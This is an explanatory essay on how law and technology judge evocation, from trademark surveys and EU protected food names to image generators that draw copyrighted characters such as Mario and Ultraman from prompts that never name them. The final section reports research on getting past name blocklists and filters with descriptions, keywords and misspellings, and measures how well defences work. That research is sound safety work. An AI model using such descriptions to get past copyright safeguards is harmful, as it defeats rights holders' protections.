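Most judges never weigh a survey result. Only 65 of the 331 opinions Beebe studied discussed a survey, and only 34 gave one any credit. Lim found almost the same proportions fifteen years later. Surveys can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and a small flaw can make one worthless. In a 2021 case about energy drinks, a judge gave no weight to a survey because participants had seen the cans in coolers that looked nothing like those in real shops.

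Lim would replace surveys with judges' own assessments, which would certainly be cheaper. But a judge's impression has no control group, and a judge who recognises Burck's outfit at once may find it hard to imagine how it looks to somebody who doesn't. A flawed survey with a sensible control is probably still a better measure of what thousands of strangers believe than one person's guess.

### Looking for similarity in the brain

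The wording of a survey can also push people towards an answer. Zhang, Good and colleagues (2023), in *From scanner to court*, tried to detect such bias by measuring similarity without asking people about it. They assembled real and invented rivals to two American products, Reese's Peanut Butter Cups and the cleaner OxiClean. Reese's rivals included Toffee Crisp, a British chocolate bar that had left the American market after a lawsuit over its packaging.

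Twenty-six people lay in a brain scanner and watched a series of packages without knowing the purpose of the study. The researchers used repetition suppression, an effect in which the brain responds less strongly to something it has just seen. If the brain responds less strongly to a Reese's package after seeing a rival's, it has apparently treated the two as alike. The researchers measured this response in a region that helps people recognise whole objects. They scaled the results so that 1 was the effect of seeing the Reese's package twice in a row and 0 was the effect of the least similar rival.

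They also surveyed 870 other people using three versions of a questionnaire. One was meant to be neutral, one favoured the owner of the original brand, partly by calling rival products "copycats", and one favoured the rival, partly by calling companies that sue "trademark bullies". For the sweets, answers to the neutral version correlated at 0.86 with the brain measure, compared with 0.40 for the version that favoured the owner and 0.17 for the one that favoured the rival. For the cleaning products, the figures were 0.71, 0.38 and 0.09. The neutral version still matched the brain measure most closely after the researchers removed the most blatant wording from the other two.

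This is a promising way to check a suspicious survey, but the researchers planted the biases themselves, and they accept that biases in real cases may be subtler. The people scanned were 22 years old on average, and each correlation is based on a small set of packages. The researchers also say that their measure can't determine how similar is too similar, because that is a value judgment.

The scanner measured how alike the packages looked, which is only part of confusion. A shopper can notice that two orange wrappers are nearly identical and still know that different companies made them. The method would be even less useful for Samsung's robot, because White's claim depended on whether readers thought she had agreed to the advertisement, and you can't learn that by measuring how much the robot looked like her.

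### Using a name without confusing anyone

If the harm is confusion, a person may sometimes use a trademark openly. Terri Welles was *Playboy*'s Playmate of the Year for 1981. In the 1990s she described herself that way on her website and put the magazine's name among the hidden keywords that search engines read. The company sued, and in *Playboy Enterprises v. Welles* (2002) the Ninth Circuit held that most of this was nominative use, meaning the use of a trademark to refer to its owner or the owner's products.

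Nominative use is lawful if the thing can't easily be identified without the trademark, the user takes no more of the mark than necessary, and the user does nothing to suggest that the owner sponsors or endorses the use. Welles's description of herself met all three conditions. The judges thought it would be absurd to make her call herself a nude model whom Mr Hefner's magazine had chosen as its leading woman of 1981. That description would have evoked *Playboy* just as surely as the name did. The judges were stricter about her site's background, which repeated the abbreviation "PMOY '81", because she didn't need it to identify herself.

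A list rule against the word "Playboy" would have overblocked by making an accurate account of Welles's career unlawful. It would also have missed a nightclub that left out the name but put a rabbit in a bow tie over the door, even though visitors might have believed that the magazine owned the club.

### The whiskey bottle and the dog toy

Parody is harder to judge because it has to evoke a famous company but usually works by making clear that the company is not responsible. VIP Products sold a squeaky dog toy shaped like a Jack Daniel's whiskey bottle. The label called it "Bad Spaniels" and replaced "Old No. 7" with "The Old No. 2 On Your Tennessee Carpet". The Ninth Circuit treated the toy as a humorous, expressive work and gave it the strong protection that some courts give to film titles. Under that approach, a trademark owner generally loses unless the use has no artistic relevance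 or explicitly misleads people about who made the work.

In *Jack Daniel's Properties v. VIP Products* (2023), the Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that this special protection does not apply when a company uses someone else's trademark as a brand for its own goods, as VIP had done with its play on the whiskey's name and bottle. In that case the ordinary test for confusion applies, even if the brand is also a joke. The joke still matters in that test, because buyers know that companies seldom mock themselves. A successful parody reminds people of the original but contrasts with it so sharply that few of them think the same company made both.

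Of the 331 lower-court opinions Beebe studied, seven considered a parody defence, and the trademark owner won only one. Beebe notes that this fits the conventional view that parody defendants generally win if they can afford to litigate. The seven opinions provide little evidence about parodists who can't afford a lawsuit and give in when a large company threatens to sue.

Jack Daniel's also had a survey, which put confusion at 29 per cent, a high figure by the usual standard. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, in a separate opinion that Justice Samuel Alito joined, warned courts to treat surveys about parodies with care. Some people may wrongly believe that every parodist needs permission. When asked whether the whiskey company approved the toy, they may say yes because they think the law requires approval, although the question would never have occurred to them in a pet shop.

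The case then went back to the trial court in Arizona, where the judge found in 2025 that the toy was not likely to confuse buyers. He still ruled against VIP, because associating the whiskey with dog excrement harmed the reputation of a famous mark. Lawyers call this dilution by tarnishment. American trademark law can therefore prohibit some evocations that mislead nobody, though only for famous marks and certain kinds of harm.

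### Should celebrities have to prove confusion?

The law professors Stacey Dogan and Mark Lemley proposed applying these limits to the right of publicity. In *What the Right of Publicity Can Learn from Trademark Law* (2006), they argued that courts had expanded the right without a convincing account of its purpose. They found the usual comparison with copyright, which rewards authors for creating things, weak because people already have plenty of reasons to become famous. They thought trademark law was a better model. Under it, a celebrity would have a claim when an advertiser misled people about an endorsement, or blurred or tarnished the meaning of the celebrity's name in a way that resembled dilution. Advertisers could raise trademark defences such as nominative use.

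Under this proposal, White could still have argued that readers thought she endorsed Samsung. But she could not have won merely because they recognised her, so the result would have been close to what Alarcon wanted. The proposal would also help the company in Judge Kozinski's example, whose commercial accidentally reminds people in Reno of a local news anchor. The anchor would have a claim only if viewers thought he had agreed to appear, or if the commercial damaged the meaning of his name.

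One difficulty is that beliefs about endorsement depend partly on the law. If courts make advertisers pay for every recognisable reference to a celebrity, the public learns that celebrities who appear in advertisements have usually agreed to it. An advertiser who then refers to a celebrity without paying will mislead people who would not have been misled under a more permissive rule. Samsung's payment to Downey had this effect on a small scale, because it gave readers a reason to think that White had been paid too. A confusion test can therefore prohibit more references over time, even if nobody changes its wording.

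A more basic objection is that some people are wronged even when the audience believes nothing false about an endorsement. Lovo allegedly sold cloned voices of the voice actors Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage under invented names, so most customers did not know who the actors were and could hardly think they had endorsed anything. A label stating that neither actor had approved the product would have prevented confusion, but it would not have given them back control of their voices.

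## European law against evoking a protected name

Since 1992, EU law has protected the names of certain regional foods and drinks against any "misuse, imitation or evocation", even if the packaging correctly states where the product comes from. An honest label can defeat a claim of likelihood of confusion, but a food company can break the EU rule by bringing a protected name to mind, even when nobody is misled. The ban covers pictures as well as words.

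### Names that belong to places

A protected designation of origin is a name, usually of a place, that only certain producers may use for a food or drink, because its qualities depend essentially on where they make it. "Queso manchego", for example, means cheese from La Mancha, in central Spain. A dairy may use the name only for sheep's-milk cheese that it makes there by traditional methods, following an official specification. Scotch Whisky has similar protection, called a geographical indication.

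EU rules forbid other sellers from doing four things: using a protected name for comparable products or in a way that exploits its reputation; misusing, imitating or evoking the name; giving false or misleading information about a product's origin or qualities; and misleading buyers about the product's origin in any other way. The last two bans already cover deception, so a ban on evocation that also required deception would add little.

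Advocate General Pitruzzella gave the usual reason for the ban in his opinion advising the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, on *Fundación Queso Manchego v IQC* (2019). He wrote that the ban mainly protects the quality and reputation of registered names against parasitic behaviour, and only secondarily protects consumers. Following the Manchego rules costs a dairy money. If a rival sells ordinary cheese with a picture on it that reminds shoppers of Manchego, it may sell more without paying those costs, even to people who know the cheese isn't Manchego.

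### From shared syllables to shared ideas

The first case concerned Cambozola, a blue cheese that a German dairy had sold in Austria since 1983. The association of Gorgonzola producers asked a Vienna court to ban the name. The packaging described the contents as German soft cheese, but shops usually cut the cheese up and sometimes sold the pieces without the packaging. The dairy argued that a mere association of ideas would not be enough in a trademark dispute.

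The Vienna judges referred the matter to the European Court of Justice, which interprets EU law for national courts and leaves them to decide the case. In *Gorgonzola* (1999), the court held that a seller can evoke a protected name without any likelihood of confusion. A product's name does so if it contains part of the protected one, so that a consumer who reads it pictures the protected product. "Cambozola" and "Gorgonzola" have four syllables each and share the last two, the cheeses look alike, and the dairy's advertising suggested that the resemblance was deliberate. The Vienna court still had to decide whether the dairy could keep its trademark, because the rules let companies keep marks they had registered in good faith before the producers applied for protection.

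Later rulings relied less on syllables. In 2008 the court found that "parmesan" evoked Parmigiano Reggiano partly because the two words, in different languages, had closely related meanings, which it called conceptual proximity. In *Viiniverla* (2016), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered Verlados, a cider spirit from the Finnish village of Verla. Finland's authorities had argued that the name shared only one syllable with Calvados and that evocation required at least two. The court told the Finnish judges that it did not matter that the name referred to a real village, or that the company sold the drink only locally and in small quantities.

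The Scotch Whisky Association then challenged the name Glen Buchenbach, which shares no syllable with "Scotch Whisky". Michael Klotz used it for a German whisky he sold online, with a label that read, in part, "Swabian Single Malt Whisky" and "German product". He explained the name as a pun on Berglen, where the distillery stood, and the Buchenbach, a local river. The association objected to "glen", a Gaelic-derived word for a narrow valley. According to Agence Europe's *Court clarifies EU law on geographical indications for spirits*, 31 of the 116 distilleries that made Scotch were named after their glen, but some whiskies made elsewhere also used the word, including Glen Breton in Canada.

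In *Scotch Whisky Association* (2018), the Court of Justice of the European Union accepted that conceptual proximity can be enough to evoke a protected name, without any similarity of spelling or sound. But according to its press release, *Judgment in Case C-44/17* (2018), it is not enough for "glen" to produce "some kind of association of ideas" with Scotch or with Scotland. The German judges had to decide whether a consumer who saw the word on a whisky would think directly of Scotch. The court considered any looser test "too vague and far-reaching" for companies to know what they were allowed to do.

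The Hamburg courts then reached different conclusions about the word. Taylor Wessing (2019), the law firm that represented the association, reported that the regional court banned the name Glen Buchenbach in February 2019 as misleading but did not consider it an evocation. Seven months later, Hamburg's higher court ruled on The Glen Els, a whisky from the Harz region. According to INTA, an association of trademark owners and lawyers, the court found that the name unlawfully evoked Scotch even though the seller had disclosed the whisky's German origin. The higher court upheld the ban on Glen Buchenbach in January 2022. Taylor Wessing (2022) also called that name an unlawful evocation, but its lawyers were explaining their own argument.

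### Don Quixote on a cheese label

Industrial Quesera Cuquerella, a company in La Mancha, makes some cheeses that qualify as Manchego and some that do not. It sold three of the non-qualifying cheeses as Adarga de Oro, Rocinante and Super Rocinante. The labels did not include the words "Manchego" or "La Mancha". The Adarga de Oro label showed a knight on a bony horse in a field with windmills and sheep, and the Rocinante label showed a horse on a plain with more windmills and sheep. The knight looked like Don Quixote de la Mancha, the hero of Miguel de Cervantes's novel, who fights windmills. Rocinante is his horse, and *adarga* is the archaic word Cervantes used for the knight's shield.

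The foundation that manages the Manchego name sued in 2012 and lost twice. *Sentencia núm. 451/2019* (2019), a later ruling by Spain's supreme court, the Tribunal Supremo, summarizes the lower courts' reasons. The first judge found that nothing on the labels looked or sounded like "queso manchego". She thought flocks and fields were normal on cheese labels, and that Rocinante and Don Quixote brought to mind the region but not the protected cheese. The provincial court mostly agreed, though it made the company remove a copy of the official Manchego label from its website. The court reasoned that La Mancha produces many cheeses, so the company was benefiting from the region's reputation for cheese and not from Manchego's in particular. It also thought the average shopper knows a cheese without the official label is not Manchego.

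The Tribunal Supremo asked the Court of Justice of the European Union whether pictures can evoke a protected name, whether signs of a region can evoke a product named after it even when a local company uses them, and which country's consumers count. The court answered the first two questions with a qualified yes. The rule forbids "any" evocation, and a picture, like a word, can bring a product to mind. The court rejected the European Commission's argument that only the ban on false or misleading information applied to pictures.

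The court left the Spanish judges to decide whether the knight, the horse and the landscapes would directly trigger an image of Manchego cheese in a consumer's mind, and whether the link between the pictures and the name was clear and direct enough to bring that name in particular to mind. A picture that evoked only La Mancha would not break the rule, but thinking of the region could lead a consumer to think of the cheese.

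Pitruzzella had doubted that the pictures alone could evoke the protected name. On his reading, the association must be strong enough and must not require complicated thought. He considered sheep, plains and windmills too generic, and thought a consumer would connect Don Quixote with La Mancha only "in a contemplative mood, through a succession of associations of ideas". But he left open whether the pictures, the names and the company's marketing might together be enough.

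In July 2019 the Tribunal Supremo found that the labels evoked the protected name Manchego. It reasoned that La Mancha, unlike most regions with a protected food, has symbols that the average consumer recognises easily, because *Don Quixote* is widely known and its hero has "de la Mancha" in his name. Seeing those symbols on a cheese would lead that consumer to think of Manchego. The company had also advertised its Manchego and non-Manchego cheeses on one website, which strengthened the association. The judges ordered it to stop using the labels and cancelled its rights in the name Rocinante for cheese.

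Pitruzzella and the Spanish judges considered the same series of associations, from a thin knight to Don Quixote, from Don Quixote to La Mancha, and from La Mancha to Manchego, its best-known cheese. The judges had a good reason to treat the picture and Manchego as closely linked, because the picture was on a cheese. On a tin of paint, the windmills might remind a shopper of La Mancha but not of Manchego.

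### The average consumer and the whole label

The test is how an imaginary "average consumer", who is reasonably well informed, observant and careful, would react to the product's name or presentation. This consumer is European, because the court wants each name to have the same protection throughout the Union.

The court lets consumers in one country establish evocation but not rule it out. Finns may recognise Verlados as a drink from Verla, but judges must disregard circumstances that rule out evocation only for one country's consumers. Spaniards probably know Cervantes better than most other Europeans, yet evocation among Spaniards alone was enough to protect Manchego across the Union. A company that wants to be safe therefore has to consider the national audience most likely to make the connection. Pitruzzella called the European consumer a legal fiction and advised applying it with particular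 caution.

Judges consider all the elements of a label together, because weak cues can add up, as they did in Vanna White's case. Windmills might suggest Holland, but not when a thin knight is riding past them. Pitruzzella added that judges should also consider how similar the products are, how the company sells its own, and whether it meant to refer to the protected name. This context can strengthen a case against a seller, but the words "German product" could not excuse Klotz, because the rule applies even when a label gives the true origin.

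### A tapas bar called Champanillo

The owner of several tapas bars in Barcelona called them Champanillo, Spanish for "little champagne", and advertised them with a picture of two champagne glasses. The organisation that represents champagne producers sued. A Barcelona court dismissed the case, relying on a 2016 decision by Spain's Supreme Court about Champín, a non-alcoholic children's drink. The Supreme Court had called the evocation of champagne "tenuous and irrelevant" because the names sounded only slightly alike and the products were different.

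On appeal, the Barcelona judges asked the Court of Justice of the European Union whether the rule covered a bar. According to its press release, *The Court specifies the conditions for the protection of products* (2021), the court replied that it did, because a bar can exploit a wine's reputation as easily as another drink can. The products don't have to be similar, although similarity can help create the clear and direct link. The law firm Cuatrecasas noted in *Protecting designations of origin and the concept of evocation* (2021) that the champagne producers did not have to prove intent, competition between the two businesses or a risk of confusion.

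In March 2022 the appeal judges ruled against the bars. According to *In victory, you deserve champagne* (Kyrylenko, 2022), they found that the names were similar in look, sound and meaning, that bars serving sparkling wine were closely connected with champagne, and that the owner was taking unfair advantage of champagne's reputation. The EU court had not said whether an evocation could be too slight to count. Its Advocate General thought it could not, because in his view there either is a clear and direct link or there isn't.

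The EU's rules had never defined evocation when the European Commission proposed a definition in 2022. Cuatrecasas quotes the proposal in *Barcelona Court rules on “Champanillo” and the “Champagne” protected designation of origin* (2022). The definition required a "direct and clear link" in the mind of a reasonably careful consumer, "thereby exploiting, weakening, diluting or being detrimental to the reputation" of the name. The second part would make advantage or harm part of the test, whereas earlier rulings had mostly treated them as the reason for having a test. Regulation (EU) 2024/1143, which grew out of that proposal, again forbids any misuse, imitation or evocation of a registered name, even if the seller states the true origin.

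### How much depends on "directly"

The rule depends on the requirement of a direct link to avoid covering every allusion, but judges have applied that requirement unevenly. The IP Helpdesk's *EU trade mark disputes* (2025) reports that in September 2025 the General Court, the lower of the EU's two main courts, upheld a decision cancelling the trademark PriSecco for alcohol-free cocktails. But GALA's *Can Port be used for olive oil* reports that the same court found no evocation of port wine in a case about olive oil called Quevedo Port. Managing IP's *Landmark Polish ruling* reports that a Polish court found that a cosmetics company had evoked Prosecco with hashtags and pictures of bubbles and sparkling-wine glasses.

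| What the seller did | Protected name | Did the judges find an unlawful evocation? |
|---|---|---|
| Called a children's drink Champín | Champagne | No, too slight |
| Called a whisky Glen Buchenbach | Scotch Whisky | No in 2019, but they banned the name as misleading |
| Called a whisky The Glen Els | Scotch Whisky | Yes |
| Put Don Quixote, windmills and sheep on cheese | Queso manchego | Yes |
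| Called tapas bars Champanillo | Champagne | Yes |
| Called alcohol-free cocktails PriSecco | Prosecco | Yes |
| Called an olive oil Quevedo Port | Port | No |
| Advertised cosmetics with bubbles and wine glasses | Prosecco | Yes, but the company appealed |

Neither the kind of product nor the number of shared letters explains these results. Olive oil is closer to wine than cosmetics are, since people put both on the table, and the olive oil's name contained the whole word "Port". Each decision may be reasonable on its own evidence, because the cosmetics company used several cues that pointed to sparkling wine, while "port" has other meanings. But a company designing a label would struggle to predict the outcome from the words "clear and direct".

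### Presuming what shoppers think

A survey could reduce this uncertainty, but the EU court has told national judges to rely essentially on "the presumed reaction of consumers". The Tribunal Supremo reasoned from the fame of the novel and did not cite a survey. That fame is good evidence that Spaniards would recognise Don Quixote, but weaker evidence that they would then think of a particular cheese.

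Both sides in the Glen Buchenbach dispute said they had measured consumers' reactions to the word "glen". The Drinks Business reports that the distillery cited surveys in which few consumers connected the word directly with Scotch, while Taylor Wessing said its research showed that a large number did. These claims could both be true, because the same share of consumers, such as 20 per cent, could be described as few or as a large number.

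Measuring evocation would require different questions from a confusion survey. A researcher could show Spanish shoppers the Rocinante label for a few seconds and ask what first came to mind, without mentioning Manchego. Many people would probably name Manchego on seeing any Spanish sheep's cheese, so a control group would need to see the same cheese with a plain label. If 55 per cent of the first group and 35 per cent of the control group named Manchego, the pictures would account for about 20 percentage points and the cheese itself for most of the rest.

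Judges would still have to decide whether 20 points was enough. The average-consumer test hides this choice because it relies on one imaginary person, who either thinks of Manchego or doesn't. Real shoppers differ, and the court has never specified what share of them must make the connection. But a survey would at least show whether judges were disagreeing about what shoppers think or about how much evocation the law should allow. GALA suggests that consumer research might have changed the result in the olive oil case.

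### Who may use the windmills

The ban is hardest to justify against a company that is telling the truth. Industrial Quesera Cuquerella makes its cheese in La Mancha, where windmills are part of the landscape. The company argued that a local business could naturally use local symbols, as other cheesemakers did. The EU court replied that the rule contains no exception for local producers, and that such an exception would let them take unfair advantage of the protected name's reputation.

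Pitruzzella thought neighbouring producers might do even more harm than distant imitators. A shopper who sees La Mancha's symbols on a cheese from La Mancha has good reason to expect Manchego. If the cheese doesn't meet the specification and tastes worse, the shopper may think less of Manchego, and dairies that paid to meet the standard have less reason to keep meeting it. This is a sound argument against some kinds of free-riding. The rule also applies only to trade and to registered names, so a novelist can still write about windmills, and a cheesemaker can look up which names to avoid.

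The argument is weaker about who created the symbols' value. Cervantes made Don Quixote famous nearly four centuries before the EU registered "queso manchego" in 1996, and the provincial court may have been right that La Mancha's cheeses had a shared reputation. The Tribunal Supremo answered that Manchego's reputation comes directly from the region and its traditional methods, even though not every local cheese meets the specification. That explains why the symbols evoke Manchego, but not why Manchego's producers should control their use on every local cheese. The company may put Don Quixote on its Manchego but not on Rocinante, one of its ordinary cheeses. A narrower rule could have let it keep the windmills but forbidden it to advertise its ordinary cheeses beside the official Manchego label.

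## Image generators that draw characters nobody named

The Spanish judges had to decide whether windmills and a thin knight would make a shopper think of Manchego. When an image generator links ordinary words to a protected character, the link is visible in the picture. In tests by He and colleagues, the words "videogame, plumber" produced pictures of Mario. A rule against typing his name can't prevent this, because the prompt doesn't contain it. A Chinese court has therefore judged one such service by the pictures it produced, and film studios are asking an American court to do much the same.

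### How ordinary words lead to one character

Most captions containing the word "plumber" in an image generator's training data probably accompany photographs of people mending pipes. Far fewer captions contain both "videogame" and "plumber". Suppose 1,000 do, and 900 of their pictures show Mario. A model trained on them will usually draw Mario when a prompt contains both words, though it might rarely do so for either word alone. The cues combine much as they did in Vanna White's case.

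The way these models generate pictures makes the effect stronger. At each step, the program usually makes two estimates of the noise it should remove, one using the user's request (R) and one using an empty request (E). It then exaggerates the difference between them:

noise to remove = E + w × (R − E)

The number w is the guidance scale, which He and colleagues set to 3 for three of their models. A value above 1 pushes the picture towards whatever is most characteristic of the words. A character who appears in most of the training pictures that match those words may then appear in nearly all the new ones.

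He and colleagues looked for the words that trigger each character by having the language model GPT-4 list 50 keywords per character. They ranked the keywords by how often each appeared with the character's name in LAION, a huge collection of captioned web pictures, and separately in collections of plain text. Image generators usually drew more of the characters when given the top keywords from captions than when given those from plain text. Five caption keywords worked almost as well as a 60-word description, and twenty worked better. This supports the idea that captions are responsible, though a stricter test would train two models on the same pictures with different captions.

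An image generator trained only on freely licensed pictures can still draw famous characters. *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (2026) shows recognisable pictures of Spider-Man, Mickey Mouse, Darth Vader and Iron Man from CommonCanvas-XL-C, a model trained only on photographs under Creative Commons licences, which permit reuse. The model probably learned the characters from photographs of costumes, toys and statues. The requests named the characters, so the test is weaker evidence of what the model would draw from a description.

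### Fifty characters and two scores

Luxi He and colleagues measured both how often safeguards missed a character and how useful the resulting images were. They tested models from 2024 or earlier, so their figures are partly out of date. They chose 50 popular characters from 18 studios, including Batman, Elsa, Pikachu and Doraemon, and ran most of their experiments on Playground v2.5, an image generator that anyone can download.

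Their detection score is the number of the 50 characters that GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can interpret images, recognised in the pictures. For their user-intent score, another model estimates the probability that the picture still shows the general thing a user would want, such as a cartoon mouse, and the researchers average this over all 50 characters. A score of about 0.75 is high. When they replaced three random letters in each name, which mostly produced irrelevant pictures, the score fell to 0.33.

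To check GPT-4V as a judge, six of the researchers labelled 200 pictures, and it agreed with the majority on 82.5 per cent of them. It reached 80 per cent on a further set of 50 characters. GPT-4V did best when the question asked about any copyrighted character. Naming the character in the question reduced its accuracy to 69 per cent, perhaps because this made the question leading, which also spoils confusion surveys. Because the six researchers were studying these characters, they may have recognised more of them than an ordinary viewer would.

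Typing a character's name produced about 60 per cent of the characters. A 60-word description without the name produced about 48 per cent, so leaving out the name protected few of them. The researchers also generated 100 descriptions of each character and ranked them by how close their numerical encoding was to that of the name. The closest descriptions produced 24 characters and the most distant produced 16.

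Misspelt names worked much less well than descriptions. Changing one random letter in each name left only 8 of the 50 characters recognisable. Adding every misspelling of "Mario" to a blocklist therefore probably addresses the smaller part of the problem, at least for a model like this one.

### Steering the picture away from a character

The researchers then tested two ways of preventing these pictures. One was prompt rewriting, which DALL·E 3 uses. They gave a language model a reconstruction of OpenAI's instructions, which told it to describe a different character. Rewriting reduced the average number of detected characters from 30 to 14, but the new prompts often kept the important cues. The rewritten request for Mario dropped his name but kept his red shirt, blue overalls, bushy moustache and red cap.

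The other was a negative prompt, a list of things the picture should not contain. It replaces the empty request E in the formula above, so the program moves the picture away from "Mario" or "red hat" at every step. The table gives averages over three runs. The descriptions come from a separate experiment, which detected slightly fewer characters than the 48 per cent above.

| Request | Negative prompt | Characters detected, out of 50 | User-intent score |
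|---|---|---|---|
| Name | None | 30.3 | 0.75 |
| Name | "Copyrighted character" | 30.3 | 0.74 |
| Name | Name and ten keywords | 20.7 | 0.72 |
| Rewritten | None | 14.3 | 0.80 |
| Rewritten | Name | 7.7 | 0.81 |
| Rewritten | Name and ten keywords | 4.3 | 0.81 |
| 60-word description | None | 21.0 | 0.78 |
| 60-word description | Name | 10.3 | 0.78 |

Combining the two methods reduced detections to about 4 without making the pictures less relevant. The combination also worked on the other downloadable image generators, though a video generator still produced about 11 of the characters. At an error rate of 17.5 per cent, the judge would be wrong about roughly nine of 50 pictures, so the figure of 4 is uncertain, but the fall from 30 is too large for those errors to explain.

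This result depends on knowing which character to avoid. The phrase "copyrighted character" had no effect as a negative prompt, probably because few captions describe a picture that way. The system could steer away from Mario's name and hat only after the request was identified as being about Mario, which is easy when the user has typed "Mario". When the user typed a description and the researchers supplied the name as a negative prompt, detections only halved, from 21 to about 10.

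He and colleagues say they assumed a working detector. They tested two simple ones on 200 descriptions of copyrighted characters and 200 ordinary requests. The better one used a language model to check whether the request resembled any copyrighted character. It caught 93.7 per cent of the descriptions and wrongly flagged 3.3 per cent of the ordinary requests.

At those rates, if one request in a hundred described a protected character, then out of 10,000 requests the detector would catch 94 of the 100 descriptions but also flag about 329 of the other 9,900. More than three-quarters of the flagged requests would be false alarms. These matter less if the user still gets a picture, steered away from the character, than if the user gets a refusal. The researchers also chose ordinary requests that were unlikely to raise copyright problems, so the test gives little evidence of how the detector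 would handle neighbouring concepts, such as a mouse in a party hat.

### Generators from 2025 and 2026

Newer systems still draw characters from descriptions. In March 2026, Hoag and colleagues tested fourteen image generators with 1,809 requests for 201 characters, celebrities and logos. Eleven of the generators were commercial, including DALL·E 3 and newer systems such as Google's Nano Banana. On average, about half of the requests that named the subject produced something recognisable, compared with 27 to 28 per cent of those that only described it. The systems refused only 7 to 8 per cent of the requests that described the subject without naming it.

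The three strictest systems, two from Amazon and one from Runway, refused about 80 per cent of the requests that used a name. They refused descriptions between a fifth and a half as often. On these systems, a user was about as likely to get a recognisable picture by describing the subject as by naming it. Most of the pictures that requests with names still produced were of logos, which these systems rarely blocked.

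These percentages can't be compared directly with the 48 per cent from 2024, because Hoag and colleagues included celebrities and logos and used a different judge. Their judge was right about only 68 per cent of a large set of labelled pictures, and it tended to report characters and brands that weren't there. The descriptions, written by a language model, were also uneven. One gave Wonder Woman golden hair instead of her usual black. Another described the actor Daniel Craig as a tall, lean man with blue eyes and a strong jaw, which would fit thousands of men. Celebrities appeared less often than anything else, perhaps partly because an actor has no fixed costume to describe.

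Some filter developers now include lookalikes in their training examples. *InGuard* (2026) presents a filter for five characters, including Elsa, SpongeBob SquarePants and Doraemon, the blue robot cat from Japanese comics. In its training data, every request to block names one of the five, while the requests to allow include other characters from the same series and lookalikes, such as "a round blue robot animal without ears". Including lookalikes should reduce overblocking, but Doraemon is himself a round blue robot without ears, so the generator may draw him in response to that request. A system whose filter learns to allow it therefore also needs a check on the picture.

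### What copyright protects in a character

Even if a person or program recognises Mario in a picture, that doesn't settle whether the picture breaks the law, because copyright protects an author's expression but not the ideas behind it. In *Nichols v. Universal Pictures* (1930), a playwright sued over a film that, like her play, was about a Jewish and an Irish family whose children marry despite their fathers' quarrel. Judge Learned Hand noted that anyone can describe a play in more and more general terms until only its theme is left. At some point the description no longer covers anything the author owns, but Hand wrote that "nobody has ever been able to fix that boundary, and nobody ever can".

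The playwright lost because the families were stock types and the film had taken little else. Hand added that the less an author develops a character, the less protection it gets. Any artist can use the idea of a plumber in a video game, but Mario's particular face, moustache, cap and overalls are together much closer to protected expression.

In *DC Comics v. Towle* (2015), the Ninth Circuit set out a test for whether copyright protects a character. Mark Towle sold full-size replicas of the Batmobile, Batman's car, and argued that copyright did not protect it. The court held that a character is protected if it has physical as well as conceptual qualities, is recognisable as the same character whenever it appears, and is especially distinctive, with some unique elements of expression. The Batmobile met the test even though its design had changed over the years, because it was always a high-tech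 crime-fighting car with a bat-like appearance.

Japan's Intellectual Property High Court has treated a character's fixed name, appearance and role as abstract concepts, which are not themselves a protected work. The owner has to point to specific expression of the character, such as a particular drawing.

Once an American court has decided that copyright protects a character, it asks whether the defendant copied the character and whether the result is substantially similar, meaning it takes enough protected expression to infringe. Courts in the Ninth Circuit compare the specific protected features, then ask whether an ordinary audience would find the works similar overall. The comparison should leave out features that follow from the idea of the character, such as a plumber's wrench.

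Reminding people of a character is not enough to infringe copyright. In 1983 the owners of Superman lost a case over *The Greatest American Hero*, a television comedy about a teacher who gets a flying suit with red tights and a cape from aliens, loses the instructions and keeps crashing into things. The federal appeals court in New York accepted that he would make viewers think of Superman, but wrote that reminding someone of a character is different from being substantially similar to it. Copyright is therefore much narrower than the European rule that protected Manchego.

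The detection score of He and colleagues measures whether a judge scoring images recognises a character, which falls between evocation and infringement. Their list includes Winnie-the-Pooh, whose first book has been out of copyright in the United States since 2022, so the judge could recognise him in a picture that infringes nothing. The judge could also overlook a close copy of an obscure character. The researchers describe recognition as related to infringement but easier to measure, and say their scores are not a legal test.

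Under American law, a person can infringe copyright without intending to. Someone who asks an image generator for a plumber, gets Mario and prints him on a T-shirt may be liable even without thinking of Nintendo. An artist who had never seen Mario and happened to draw a similar plumber would have a defence, because she copied nothing. That defence is hard to apply when a model learned from pictures of Mario and its user didn't know this.

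### Ultraman in Guangzhou

*SCLA v. AI Company* (Guangzhou Internet Court, 2024) concerned a blocklist that had missed a character's name. The character was Ultraman, a silver giant with red markings and the hero of a long-running Japanese television franchise. The company that held the Chinese rights sued the operator of a website, called Tab in the judgment, that offered its members an image generator using another company's model. The court held the operator directly liable for copyright infringement, possibly the first such ruling against a generative AI service anywhere.

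*生成AI による著作権侵害の一考察* (呉, 2025), a Japanese law article on infringement by generative AI, describes how the judges compared ten generated pictures with one version of the character, Ultraman Tiga. They listed seven features of Tiga, including egg-shaped eyes on either side of a central line and a V-shaped chest guard with silver and yellow stripes. Three pictures had the first three features and were substantially similar to the original. The other seven kept some of the original expression but added something new, such as an illustrated style or another cartoon character's body. The judges treated these as unauthorised adaptations.

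After receiving the lawsuit, the operator blocked the word "Ultraman" and longer keywords containing it. Wolters Kluwer's *“Awaken, the warrior of light” What lessons can we learn from Ultraman?* reports that users could still get pictures of him by typing "Tiga" alone. This gap was easy to fix, because any fan could have added "Tiga" to the list. The operator would still have faced the harder problem of users who describe him without naming him, such as by asking for a silver giant with egg-shaped eyes.

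The court set a standard for the pictures rather than listing words for the operator to block, and lawyers have worded that standard differently. According to the law firm KWM's *China's First Case on AIGC Output Infringement*, the service must stop generating anything substantially similar to the Ultraman works when users enter "any Ultraman-related prompts". Mondaq's *The Guangzhou Internet Court concludes first instance hearing* describes the duty as applying only when people use the service normally.

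The difference matters for indirect prompts. KWM's wording could make the operator responsible both when a parent asks for "Tiga", which is normal use, and when somebody spends an evening refining a description until it gets past the filter, which probably isn't. The narrower reading fits better with the court's remark, quoted by Wolters Kluwer, that providers should take "reasonable and affordable precautions", and its warning against overburdening a young industry. On either reading, a picture that merely reminds viewers of Ultraman is allowed, because the standard is substantial similarity.

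The rights holder asked for 300,000 yuan in damages and received 10,000, about 1,270 euros, partly because the blocklist had worked to some extent. The court also faulted the operator for giving rights holders no way to complain, not warning users about infringement and not labelling its pictures. It refused to order the operator to remove Ultraman from the training data because the operator had not trained the model.

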